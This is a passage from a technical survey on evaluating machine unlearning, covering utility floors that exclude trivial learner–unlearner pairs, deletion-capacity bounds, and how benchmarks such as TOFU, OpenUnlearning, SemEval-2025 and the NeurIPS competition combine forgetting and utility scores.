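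The requirement must therefore hold across a range of tasks. The best constant over all possible coins is 0.5, and its excess risk reaches 0.25 on a coin that always lands the same way. Any limit below 0.25 that must hold for every coin therefore excludes all constants. The mean learner meets the 0.01 limit on every coin with 25 or more flips, as long as nobody deletes any flips.

The same issue affects a theorem by Sekhari and colleagues, which states that for some problems, deletion capacity is at most a fixed fraction of the dataset, even if the unlearner can see the retain set. The theorem is worded as if this limit holds for every learner on a single data distribution. A constant learner that happened to return the best model for that distribution would be a counterexample, so the distribution must depend on the learner.

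The original definition of (α, β)-accuracy also excludes constant learners, because it must hold for every dataset. If all data points lie between 0 and 10, the best constant is 5, and its loss can exceed the minimum by 25. Any α below 25 therefore excludes every constant learner. Choosing the constant at random does not help if β is at most one half, because no single constant has a loss within α of the minimum both when all the data are 0 and when they are all 10.

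| Condition | What it compares | Does the trivial pair pass? |
|---|---|---|
| (α, β)-accuracy in Mercuri and colleagues | Unlearned model with retrained reference | Yes |
| Utility gap in Brimhall and colleagues | Original model with retrained reference | Yes |
| Closeness on empty requests | Unlearner's output with its input | Yes |
| (α, β)-accuracy in *Descent-to-Delete* | Unlearned model with the best model for the remaining data | No, if α is small enough |
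| Deletion capacity in Sekhari and colleagues | Unlearned model with the best model for new data | No, if required on every task |

The first three conditions compare the outputs of the learner and unlearner only with each other. If both always return the same constant model, their outputs are identical, so comparing them cannot reveal a fault. Only a performance requirement tied to the task, such as a maximum loss or a minimum accuracy, rules out this trivial pair.

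An evaluator must also decide which data the floor applies to. *Descent-to-Delete* and Ullah and colleagues measure loss on the remaining training data. In the coin example, exact subtraction always achieves the lowest possible loss on that data, because it returns the mean of the remaining flips. Sekhari and colleagues object that such a guarantee may not ensure good performance on new data. If someone deleted every head, for example, the remaining flips would give a poor estimate of the coin's bias. Retraining from scratch would give the same estimate, so the error comes from the remaining data, not the unlearner. Reporting the retrained reference's excess risk alongside the unlearned model's lets readers see where the error comes from.

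Allouah and colleagues set a separate minimum utility for forget sets that do not resemble the test data, such as corrupted records. In that case, only the retain set comes from the test distribution. The unlearner must then undo any harm the corrupted records did, rather than make up for the loss of good ones.

### Why the comparison model must be accurate too

Deletion capacity requires a minimum utility from the model released after a deletion. In the empty-request form, the unlearner also produces the comparison model, U(A(S \ F), ∅), but deletion capacity sets no minimum for that model. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) shows that an unlearner can look better by adding noise to the comparison model.

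They study losses that are smooth, bowl-shaped functions of a model's d parameters, and they let the unlearner keep the whole dataset. Call the best fit to the full data w_full and the best fit to the retain set w_retain. Let r be an upper limit on the distance between the two for any permitted forget set. The algorithm that exploits the gap, Algorithm 2 in the paper, works as follows:

1. It checks the request and the size of the dataset. If the request is empty and the dataset is smaller than the original n examples, it is producing a comparison model.
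2. For a comparison model, it returns a random point from a wide ball around w_retain.
3. After a real deletion, it usually returns a random point from a small ball around w_full, which is the best fit to data that include the forget set. With a small probability it returns a point from the wide ball instead.

The wide ball contains the small one, so the comparison model could also have been at any point where the unlearned model could be. The algorithm sets the sizes and probabilities so that the ratio between the two distributions stays within e^ε.

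With two parameters and ε = 4, for example, the small ball has a radius of 0.27r and the wide one 1.27r. After a real deletion, the algorithm draws from the small ball around w_full 98 percent of the time, so the released model is almost always close to the one that the developer was asked to replace. It is also accurate, because all the data come from the distribution of interest and w_full uses more of them than w_retain does. The comparison model is much noisier than necessary.

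Regehr and colleagues call this behaviour "contrary to the spirit of machine unlearning" and propose a stronger definition of utility. It requires low excess risk for every distribution of data, every dataset size from n − m to n, and every request that leaves at least n − m examples. These cases include an empty request on a smaller dataset, so the comparison model must be accurate too.

Their main algorithm, Algorithm 1, is designed for this definition. It treats the two models alike. It usually draws the comparison model from a small ball around w_retain, and the unlearned model from a small ball of the same size around w_full. In both cases it occasionally draws from a wide ball around w_retain. The table gives the average squared distance of each model from the best fit to the data it was given, again for two parameters and ε = 4:

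| Algorithm | Comparison model, from w_retain | Unlearned model, from w_full |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 2 | 0.81r² | At most 0.07r² |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.39r² | At most 0.48r² |

An evaluator would prefer Algorithm 2 by a wide margin if they looked only at the unlearned model, but would prefer Algorithm 1 if they looked at the worse of the two models.

The weaker definition's advantage is much smaller when ε is small compared with the number of parameters, d. Under that definition, the best achievable excess risk includes a term for unlearning of about (m/n)² e^(−2ε/d). Under the stronger definition, d + 2 replaces d. The term is about seven times smaller under the weaker definition with two parameters and ε = 4, but only about 3 percent smaller with ten parameters and ε = 1.

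The same trick works in the retraining form if the learner adds noise whenever it receives fewer than n examples. Evaluators should therefore apply the utility floor to the retrained reference too, and train that reference as carefully as the original model.

### What utility costs

Regehr and colleagues also work out how much unlearning must reduce accuracy under their stronger definition. The table compares the excess risk of three approaches for n = 100,000 examples, d = 10 parameters and ε = 1. The formulas ignore constant and logarithmic factors, so the figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

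| Approach | Excess risk | m = 100 deletions | m = 10,000 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private learner, no update | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1/n + (m/n)² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 |
| Best possible | 1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.008 |

The 1/n term is the ordinary error from learning on a finite sample, which is present even without deletions. The (m/n)² term comes from the worst-case choice of forget set. Deleting m heads from the results of n fair coin flips shifts the estimated probability of heads by about m/(2n), and the excess risk is the square of that shift. The (m/n)² term is larger than 1/n once m exceeds √n, which is about 316 here.

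For 100 deletions, the private learner's excess risk is ten times that of retraining, because it must add enough noise in advance to cover every possible request. For 10,000 deletions, its excess risk bound is about 1, roughly what a constant learner can guarantee on these problems.

When ε is no larger than about d, no method improves on retraining by more than a constant factor times a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. When ε is much larger than d, the best method is far more accurate than retraining. With 10,000 deletions and ε = 60, its excess risk is about 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.01 for retraining. But at ε = 60 the probabilities of an outcome may differ by a factor of about 10²⁶, so the guarantee of forgetting is practically meaningless. Allowing a positive δ does not improve the rate, although it often does in differential privacy.

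The proof of the lower bound shows why forgetting limits accuracy:

1. Build a dataset in which most points are zero and a small fraction, m/(5n), equal some vector v. The mean to be estimated is then mv/(5n).
2. Delete all the nonzero points. With high probability there are at most m of them.
3. The retain set is now all zeros, whatever v was.
4. The unlearned model must therefore be close in distribution to the same comparison model for every v.
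5. There are many possible vectors v pointing in different directions, and one distribution cannot put much probability near all of their means.

If ε = 0, the unlearned model must have exactly the same distribution for every v, so on these datasets even a good method behaves like a constant learner. A larger ε allows the unlearned model to retain some information about v. The stronger definition also requires the comparison model to be accurate, so it must stay close to zero. This leaves it less probability to spread over the other means, which produces the extra 2 in the exponent.

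These rates are for an unlearner that can store all the data. Sekhari and colleagues designed one that keeps only a summary whose size does not grow with the dataset. For a model with d parameters trained on n examples, it can delete about n/d^(1/4) examples while keeping excess risk below 0.01, compared with n/√d for methods based on differential privacy, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 parameters, this means deleting about a tenth of the dataset instead of a hundredth.

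The choice of floor also affects how many deletions are possible. For bowl-shaped losses with a well-defined minimum (strongly convex losses), Huang and Canonne prove that an unlearner with no stored information beyond the model can delete about

nε√α / √(d log(1/δ))

examples with an excess risk of at most α, and that no such unlearner can do better by more than a constant factor. For n = 100,000, d = 10, ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and α = 0.01, this is about 930 examples. Tightening α to 0.0001 reduces it to about 93. For convex losses in general, α replaces √α, and the same change reduces the number from about 93 to about one. A reported deletion capacity therefore means little without the value of α.

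A strict utility floor can also remove the advantage of unlearning over retraining. The method of Ullah and colleagues saves computation only when the permitted error on the training data is larger than about 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. For 100,000 examples, this threshold is about 0.003, though it is lower for models with few parameters. Below the threshold, the method retrains after every deletion request.

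### Unlearning from the model and forget set alone

Utility requirements also determine whether unlearning is possible using only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* derives a lower bound on ε from the collision described earlier, in which different datasets produce the same trained model but different retrained models.

The median provides a small example. Consider two datasets:

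- S₁ = −10, −10, 0, 0, 0
- S₂ = 0, 0, 0, 10, 10

Both have a median of 0. If someone deletes two zeros, the median of S₁ becomes −10 and that of S₂ becomes 10. The paper measures closeness by Rényi divergence, another way to compare distributions, but the argument is easier to follow with the ratio limit e^ε and δ = 0:

1. The unlearner receives the model 0 and a request to delete two zeros in both cases, so its output has the same distribution in both.
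2. The comparison models come from running an empty request on −10 and on 10. By the condition on empty requests, each stays within a distance r of where it started, except with probability at most Γ(r).
3. If r is below 10, the region around −10 and the region around 10 do not overlap. The unlearned model therefore falls outside at least one of them with probability at least one half.
4. The corresponding comparison model falls outside that region with probability at most Γ(r). The ratio between the two probabilities is at least 1/(2Γ(r)), so e^ε ≥ 1/(2Γ(r)).

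ε must be at least 3.9 if Γ(r) = 0.01, and at least 6.2 if Γ(r) = 0.001. A lazy unlearner, which never changes a model on an empty request, cannot achieve any finite ε on this example.

More datasets can make the bound stronger. If N datasets produce the same model but N well-separated retrained models, at least one of the N regions receives no more than 1/N of the unlearner's probability. Then e^ε must be at least N(1 − Γ(r)). With 1,000 datasets, ε must be at least 6.2 even if Γ(r) is one half.

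Such collisions are common. The paper proves that they exist for any learner that minimises the number of training errors, if a limited number of labelled examples can single out any one of its possible classifiers. For hard-margin support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart after a single deletion. An unlearner that responds to empty requests by adding a fixed amount of Gaussian noise therefore cannot guarantee any finite ε for that learner.

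Without the utility condition, the bound no longer constrains ε. Γ(r) equals 1 at every distance, so the inequality in step 4 becomes e^ε ≥ 1/2, which is always true. For a deterministic learner such as the median, the formal theorem takes the strongest bound over distances where Γ(r) lies strictly between 0 and 1, and no such distances remain. An unlearner that always returns 0 then achieves ε = 0 on the median example.

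The same happens to the paper's bound on how much information a model must store. For example, one learner returns the leftmost positive example from 1,000 training points on a line of 1,024,000 positions. On the distribution of datasets used in the proof, its output carries 10 bits of information about the data. To support deletions of up to 100 points, the model must carry at least 1,000 bits if empty requests never change it, but the bound falls to zero if they may change it arbitrarily.

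Restoring the condition on empty requests does not rule out the trivial pair, so a definition for this setting must also require the learner to reach a minimum accuracy.

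## Scoring forgetting and utility together

Experimenters can exclude the constant learner by choosing the learner themselves. In the age-estimation competition described earlier, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Triantafillou and colleagues supplied the starting model, with a test accuracy of 96.43 percent, so no team could enter a constant learner. The unlearner can still return any model, so the trivial solution in such a benchmark is a collapsed model, one that has lost most of its other abilities along with what it knew about the forget set.

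An evaluation that guards against this has six steps:

1. Fix the learner, the data and the computing budget.
2. Choose at least one measure of forgetting and one of utility.
3. Score dummy models, whose quality the evaluator already knows.
4. Rescale each measure so that a useless model scores 0 and a good reference scores 1.
5. Combine the measures.
6. Report the separate scores and the dummies' scores next to the combined one.

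### Fixing the learner and the budget

Without a limit on computation, retraining from scratch would get the best score. The NeurIPS competition required each entry to process 512 models within eight hours, which is under a minute per model. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition for language models that also had a time limit. Its organisers asked teams for code rather than finished models and ran it on private documents. A team with the private retain set could otherwise have trained a fresh model on it and scored well without unlearning anything.

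Some studies vary the starting model on purpose. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, apply the same unlearning methods to networks from before and after "grokking", a jump in test accuracy that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. In such a comparison, each starting model needs its own retrained reference. The evaluator should also measure utility on one common scale, such as accuracy on the same test images, because a model that had learned little would otherwise score well just by having little accuracy to lose.

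### Choosing the measures

A measure of forgetting should separate models that have the knowledge in question from models that never had it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) tested twelve measures on 60 language models, half of which had been trained on the target facts. It rated each measure by how often a model with the knowledge outscores one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest, reached 0.92. ROUGE, which counts the words that the model's answer shares with the correct one, reached only 0.79, partly because a model can match the wording of a sentence without having learned the fact in it.

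Utility tests should cover material similar to the forget set as well as material different from it. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark built from 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A model learns all 200 and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The utility tests ask about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. When one method unlearned ten authors, scores fell most on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts, so a test of general facts alone would have missed the damage.

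A single question can also test both goals. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) uses questions about both a forgotten author and a retained author, and compares the response with a separate reference answer for each. A model that answers every question with gibberish reveals nothing about the forgotten author, but it also fails the part about the retained author.

### Dummy models on CIFAR-10

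CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In this example, a network classifies 99 percent of its training images and 94 percent of its test images correctly, and an unlearning method must make it forget all 5,000 training images of aeroplanes. The accuracies of the original and retrained models are round figures for illustration. The membership test uses equal numbers of forgotten and unseen aeroplane images.

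| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test images, nine retained classes | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, left untouched | 99% | 99% | 94% | Above 50% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 99% | 94% | 50% |
| Always answers "dog" | 0% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 50% |
| Guesses among ten classes | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The first row also covers the identity unlearner. The classifier that always answers "dog" labels one in nine retained images correctly. It matches the retrained reference exactly on the forget set, and it passes the membership test, like the random classifier described earlier, so only the two utility columns show that it is useless.

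The forgotten and unseen images in the membership test need the same mix of labels. Suppose the evaluator compared forgotten aeroplanes with unseen images from all ten classes. The "dog" classifier labels the dogs correctly, and they make up a tenth of the unseen images and none of the forgotten ones. An attacker who calls correctly labelled images unseen and all others forgotten is right 55 percent of the time, although the classifier contains no information about its training data.

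Suppose instead that the forget set is 5,000 training images drawn evenly from all ten classes. Retraining still uses many similar images, so the retrained reference should be about as accurate on the forget set as on test images.

| Model | Forget set | Distance from reference | Retain set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, left untouched | 99% | 5 points | 99% | 94% |
| Retrained reference | 94% | 0 points | 99% | 94% |
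| Always answers "dog" | 10% | 84 points | 10% | 10% |

The "dog" classifier ranks first, well ahead of the retrained reference, if lower accuracy on the forget set counts as better, but it ranks last if models are ranked by how close they are to the reference.

"Lower is better" is still a common convention for accuracy on the removed data. Liang and Li use it on CIFAR-10 even though they remove only 15 or 50 percent of the images in two classes. A network retrained without those images would presumably still recognise many of them, so the correct target is well above zero. They also treat 50 percent on a membership test as ideal. A classifier that always names one of the other eight classes would get a perfect score on both measures, although their retain and test accuracies would reveal the failure.

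Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measure distance from the reference on all three sets and multiply the results. They call the metric "tug-of-war", or ToW:

ToW = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test)

Each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained reference. For the models above, the formula gives:

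| Model | Aeroplanes forgotten | Random images forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1 | 1 |
| Original, left untouched | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Always answers "dog" | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The collapsed model gets a low ToW in both cases. With random images, however, an unlearner that does nothing scores 0.95. Zhao and colleagues explain that if a network has not memorised an example, its prediction hardly depends on whether the example was in the training set, so the original model already behaves like the retrained one. A ToW of 0.97 here would mean that the method had closed only 40 percent of the gap between doing nothing and retraining. Readers can work this out only if the evaluator also reports the untouched model's score.

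Accuracy on the forget set is a coarse measure of forgetting. When Triantafillou and colleagues compared the models' outputs in more detail, they found very different forgetting scores for several methods whose forget-set accuracy was similarly far from the reference.

A second retrained model is another useful dummy because it shows what score a perfect method could get. Maini and colleagues compared models trained on 90, 95 and 99 percent of their data. On forgotten authors that neither model had seen, every pair passed their forgetting test easily, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. If two retrained models failed to match, the measure would be detecting ordinary variation between training runs.

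### Subtracting chance

Guessing earns points on many tests. The evaluator can remove them by rescaling:

rescaled utility = (u − c) / (r − c)

Here u is the model's score, c is the chance level, and r is the score of the retrained reference, or of the original model if no retrained model is available. The evaluator sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. On unbalanced data, c should be the accuracy of the best constant answer.

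Take a language model that scores 65 percent on two tests with four options per question, one on hazardous knowledge and one on general knowledge. Define forgetting as the share of above-chance hazardous knowledge that the model loses:

forgetting = (0.65 − hazardous score) / (0.65 − 0.25)

A real unlearning method lowers the score on the hazardous test to 37 percent and the score on the general test to 60 percent. Its forgetting is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7 and its raw utility is 0.60. A collapsed model guesses on both tests and scores 25 percent on each, so its forgetting is 1.0 and its raw utility is 0.25.

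The raw averages are almost tied, at 0.65 for the real method and 0.625 for the collapsed model. If the real method's general score had been 54 percent, the collapsed model would have had the higher average. After rescaling, the collapsed model's utility is 0 and the real method's is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875.

| Rule | Collapsed model | Untouched model | Real method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, raw utility | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.65 |
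| Product, raw utility | 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Harmonic mean, raw utility | 0.40 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Average, rescaled utility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Product, rescaled utility | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Harmonic mean, rescaled utility | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

The harmonic mean of two scores a and b is 2ab / (a + b). Only the product and the harmonic mean with rescaled utility give both trivial solutions a score of zero.

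A collapsed model won't always score exactly zero, because test scores vary by chance. On a test of 400 four-option questions, a model that guesses gets 27 percent or more right about one time in five. Its rescaled utility is then at least 0.05, and at 27 percent the harmonic mean is about 0.1.

Tests with written answers also have a chance level. Before the language model Llama-2-7B was trained on facts about Maini and colleagues' invented authors, its answers to questions about them already had a ROUGE score of 0.36, because they shared ordinary words with the correct answers. After training, the score was 0.98. A ROUGE score of 0.5 on the retained authors therefore represents only about 22 percent of the improvement from training. The evaluator should set c with a fluent model that doesn't know the facts, because a model that writes gibberish would score near zero.

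### Ways to combine the scores

Averaging lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. Even after rescaling, a model that forgets everything and a model that forgets nothing each get half the maximum score.

The **product** of the scores is zero if any score is zero. It also shrinks as the evaluator adds tests, since two scores of 0.9 give 0.81 and five give 0.59, so products can only be compared between evaluations with the same number of measures. Using two utility tests and one forgetting test also gives utility twice the weight of forgetting.

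The **harmonic mean** is also zero if any score is zero, but five scores of 0.9 still give 0.9. The lowest score has the most influence, so scores of 1.0 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, compared with an average of 0.55.

**Minimum utility.** The evaluator rejects any model below a utility floor and ranks the rest by forgetting. This suits a developer who knows how much damage is acceptable, but a floor set as a percentage of the raw score is more lenient than it looks. *CALIBURN* (2026), for example, considers a method satisfactory if it achieves over 80 percent of the forgetting achieved by RMU, an established method, and its utility drops by no more than 15 percent. The base model scored 58.1 percent on MMLU, where guessing earns 25 percent. If the limit is relative, the score may fall to 49.4 percent, a loss of about 26 percent of the model's above-chance score.

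**Trade-off curve.** Most unlearning methods have a setting for how strongly they forget. The evaluator can run each method at several settings and plot forgetting against utility. Maini and colleagues plot the two after each pass through the forget set. The curves for two methods zigzagged. Utility first dropped sharply, then recovered while forgetting got worse, so the result depended heavily on when unlearning stopped.

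Readers often look for the models on the outer edge of such a plot, where no other model is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Both trivial solutions can lie on that edge. In the four-option example, no model forgets more than the collapsed one. If a retrained reference exists, adding it to the plot solves this problem, because it forgets as much as required and is far more useful than the collapsed model.

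**Comparison at matched utility.** The evaluator brings all methods to the same utility and then compares how much they forgot. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) does this by mixing each model's parameters from before and after unlearning. A factor between 0 and 1 sets the proportions, and the evaluator adjusts it until performance on data outside the forget set reaches the chosen level. This avoids rerunning every method at new settings. *GRU* (2025) applies the idea at 85, 90 and 95 percent of the original utility.

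A collapsed model should do badly in this comparison, because the evaluator would have to mix in so much of the original model that most of the forgotten knowledge would probably return. But the scores are for the mixture, not the model that the unlearner produced, so a developer who plans to release the unmixed model still needs to score it separately.

### The NeurIPS competition score

Triantafillou and colleagues multiply a forgetting score, 𝓕, by two measures of utility:

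final score = 𝓕 × (retain accuracy of unlearned model / retain accuracy of retrained model) × (test accuracy of unlearned model / test accuracy of retrained model)

The forgetting score starts from the estimate of ε described earlier, which the evaluator calculates separately for each photograph in the forget set. Each photograph earns a number of points:

H(ε) = 2 / 2^n(ε), where n(ε) = floor(ε / 0.5)

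𝓕 is the average number of points. The printed definition gives n = 0 when ε is below 0.5, but the paper also says that n starts at 1. If n starts at 1, a photograph with ε below 0.5 gets one point, and each further increase of 0.5 in ε halves the points. A photograph with ε = 2.2 gets one sixteenth of a point.

A classifier that gives the same output for every photograph would usually get a forgetting score near zero. Its output for a given photograph is identical in all 512 runs, whereas the retrained models' outputs vary. An attack that checks for that one value can separate the two groups perfectly, and when it does, the evaluator sets ε to infinity and awards no points.

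This defence has a gap. The evaluation ignores any attack for which exactly one of the two error rates is zero, on the assumption that too few samples caused the zero. Suppose the fixed output falls among the retrained models' outputs. An attack may then label every unlearned model correctly but mislabel a few retrained ones as unlearned, so only one error rate is zero and the attack is ignored. The classifier then fails only if another attack uses a narrow enough range.

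The utility part of the formula only partly protects against trivial solutions, because it doesn't subtract chance accuracy. One age group is by far the most common in the data. If it made up 60 percent of the photographs, a classifier that always chose it would have accuracy ratios of roughly 0.61 and 0.62, assuming the retrained model is about as accurate as the original. Multiplied together, these ratios would let the classifier keep 38 percent of its forgetting score, whereas it would keep none if chance accuracy were subtracted.

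### TOFU's two scores

Maini and colleagues report utility and forgetting separately. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, from three measures on each of the three utility tests. They chose the harmonic mean so that one very low score would sharply lower the result. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.71 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

One of the three measures is based on the truth ratio, which is also the basis of the forgetting score:

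truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased correct answer

The truth ratio is the average probability a model gives the wrong answers divided by the probability it gives the correct one, with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. One question is about the genre an invented author writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. If the adjusted probabilities are 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.3 on average for the wrong ones, the truth ratio is 0.5. A model with no preference between correct and wrong answers has a ratio of about 1. For the utility tests, the score is 1 minus the ratio, or 0 if that is negative, so a model without the knowledge scores about 0.

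To score forgetting, the evaluator calculates the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained reference. (In TOFU the reference is a pretrained model that learned only the retained authors.) A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios. It finds D, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, and turns it into a p-value. For two sets of k questions each, the formula in the paper gives:

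p = 2 e^(−kD²)

A high p-value means that the test cannot tell the models apart, which counts as good forgetting.

The p-value depends heavily on the number of questions. At the usual 0.05 level, the test rejects a model with 400 questions if D is above 0.10, but with 40 questions only if D is above 0.30. A method can therefore pass on a small forget set with a value of D that would fail on a large one.

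Maini and colleagues warn that a model that produces gibberish or has random parameters may pass the forgetting test, because it assigns equally low probability to right and wrong answers. Their own dummy results don't support this. They expected a random model to have high p-values on the forget set, but their table gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 20 forgotten authors and 0.0005 for two. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) also reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁷ for three models whose utility had fallen to zero after gradient ascent, which raises a model's error on the forget set without limit.

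Some collapsed models still pass the forgetting test. In Maini and colleagues' experiments with larger forget sets, the models that achieved high forgetting scores had become unusable. The forgetting test alone therefore doesn't reliably catch collapse, but TOFU's utility score does, because gibberish shares almost no words with the correct answers.

The same table includes another dummy, a pretrained model that never saw any of the invented authors. It fails the test, with a p-value of 0.003 on the 20 forgotten authors. It knows nothing about them, but it also knows nothing about the retained authors, and what the reference learned from those evidently affects its answers. A model can therefore lack the facts and still not match the reference. The test is also sensitive to wording. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that the forgetting score changes considerably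 depending on whether the evaluator uses the original answers or paraphrases.

### OpenUnlearning's harmonic mean

Dorna and colleagues combine three scores from the TOFU task into one harmonic mean:

- Memorisation is the harmonic mean of four terms, each equal to 1 minus a measure of remaining knowledge. Higher scores mean less knowledge.
- Privacy is the harmonic mean of four scores for how closely the model matches the retrained reference on membership tests.
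- Utility is the harmonic mean of TOFU's utility score and a fluency score from a classifier that detects gibberish, both relative to the original model.

A collapsed model would score about zero because its utility is about zero. The untouched model also scores 0.00 because its memorisation score is 0.00. The retrained reference scores 0.58, even though every method should match it. Its memorisation score is 0.31 because it can still guess some answers about authors it never saw. The formula counts any remaining success as a failure to forget, so a method can improve its memorisation score by forgetting more than retraining would.

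The privacy score counteracts this. GradDiff, which raises error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, scores 0.97 for memorisation, 0.79 for utility and 0.003 for privacy, which gives it an overall score of 0.009. When Dorna and colleagues leave privacy out, GradDiff's score rises to 0.87 and it ranks first. The retrained reference would score 0.47 under the same two-part formula, although their table still lists its three-part score of 0.58. The two-part formula therefore rewards GradDiff for moving away from the reference, although GradDiff has not collapsed.

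### The SemEval score and its floor

The SemEval competition covered three types of document: invented stories, invented biographies and real biographies. For each type, the organisers tested whether the model could complete passages and answer questions, on both the forget set and the retain set, which gives 12 scores. As *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a paper by one of the teams, explains, the organisers subtract each forget-set score from 1 and take the harmonic mean of all 12. They then calculate a membership score:

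membership score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

AUC measures how well an attacker separates forgotten documents from unseen ones, and a value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The formula penalises deviations from 0.5 in both directions, so a model that is unusually bad on forgotten documents also loses points. The final score is the ordinary average of the 12-part harmonic mean, the membership score and accuracy on MMLU.

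A collapsed model that gives every possible next word equal probability fails on the retain set, so its harmonic mean is about 0. Its membership score is about 1 and its MMLU accuracy is about 0.25, for a final score of 0.42. This useless model would have come fourth among the larger models, which have 7 billion parameters, because the third-placed team scored 0.470 and the fourth scored 0.376.

Ramakrishna and colleagues anticipated such entries and excluded "trivial solutions" by requiring the larger model to keep an MMLU accuracy above 0.371, which is 75 percent of its accuracy before unlearning. A team called SHA256 scored 0.711, higher than the eventual winner's 0.706, but the organisers disqualified it because its MMLU accuracy had fallen to 0.275.

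Subtracting chance makes the difference clearer. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a 46 percent loss on MMLU, from 0.509 to 0.275. Measured from the chance level of 0.25, the loss is about 90 percent. The floor of 0.371 is also low by this standard, since a model with that score has lost about half of its above-chance accuracy.

If the organisers had rescaled MMLU and taken the harmonic mean of the three final components, the winner would have scored 0.82 and SHA256 0.25, which would have separated them without a floor. An ordinary average can also hide weak forgetting. The second-placed team's membership score was only 0.048, but its other scores made up for it. The team's own paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), argues that membership scores and ROUGE are not enough to show that unlearning succeeded.

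The organisers set no floor for the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model because its MMLU accuracy was close to chance before unlearning. The five leading teams' models scored between 0.242 and 0.250 on MMLU after unlearning. MMLU could not reveal damage to this model, so the utility part of the final score added nearly the same amount for everyone. Before using a test to measure utility, an evaluator should check that the original model scores well above chance on it.

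### What to report

Papers should report the combined score with its components, the scores of the dummy models, and the values used for chance and for the retrained reference. Readers can then combine the components by a different rule and see whether the ranking changes. For methods with random steps, readers also need the spread over several runs, including several runs of the retrained reference.

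Evaluators should choose the rule and any floor before they see the results, and should say how much the teams knew about both. Most SemEval entries for the larger model finished above the MMLU floor, and Ramakrishna and colleagues think this is because teams deliberately stopped unlearning before their scores fell below it. The NeurIPS organisers kept the details of their attacks secret and calculated the final ranking on a new split of the data, so that teams could not tailor their methods to the evaluation.

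The report should also state which score the developers used to tune each method. Dorna and colleagues gave every method 27 tuning trials and selected the settings by the harmonic mean of memorisation and utility. They left privacy out because measuring it requires a retrained reference model, which a developer would not normally have. The tuning therefore favoured settings that forget more than retraining does, which the final ranking penalised. Methods that ranked low may have had better settings among their 27 trials.

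## What benchmark results show about methods that forget by damaging the model

Experiments have often found models that appear to have forgotten the forget set completely but have also lost much of their other ability. To judge such a result, readers need to know how much of that loss retraining without the forget set would also have caused.

### Fisher forgetting on CIFAR-10

In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and applied several methods to forget all training images of one class. One method, Fisher forgetting, adds random noise to the parameters and uses the retain set to calculate how much. It reduced accuracy on the forgotten images to 1.80 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on the retained images by 38.35 percentage points.

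| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test images, nine retained classes | ToW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.92% | 99.97% | 84.83% | 0.001 |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 100% | 85.74% | 1 |
| Fisher forgetting | 1.80% | 61.62% | 54.20% | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.84% | 97.16% | 80.42% | 0.85 |
| Boundary Shrink | 5.94% | 99.24% | 83.13% | 0.91 |

The last column shows tug-of-war (ToW) scores, calculated from the paper's figures with the formula in the previous section. Boundary Shrink, one of the paper's methods, retrains the network to give each forgotten image the label of the most similar other class. Fisher forgetting ranks best of the three methods on forget-set accuracy but worst on ToW.

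Any loss of utility has two parts:

original − unlearned = (original − retrained) + (retrained − unlearned)

Some of the performance a method loses would also be lost by retraining, and the rest is avoidable. For Fisher forgetting on the retain set, the first part is −0.03 and the second is 38.38, for a total of 38.35, so all of the damage was avoidable. Retraining would also have been quicker, since Fisher forgetting took about 2,700 seconds and the original training took at most 1,000.

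The Fisher model's forgetting was also doubtful, because a membership attack on it had a success rate of zero, far below the rate on the retrained reference. *Boundary Unlearning* interprets this as a sign that the forgotten images had become conspicuous.

### Why gradient ascent tends to collapse a model

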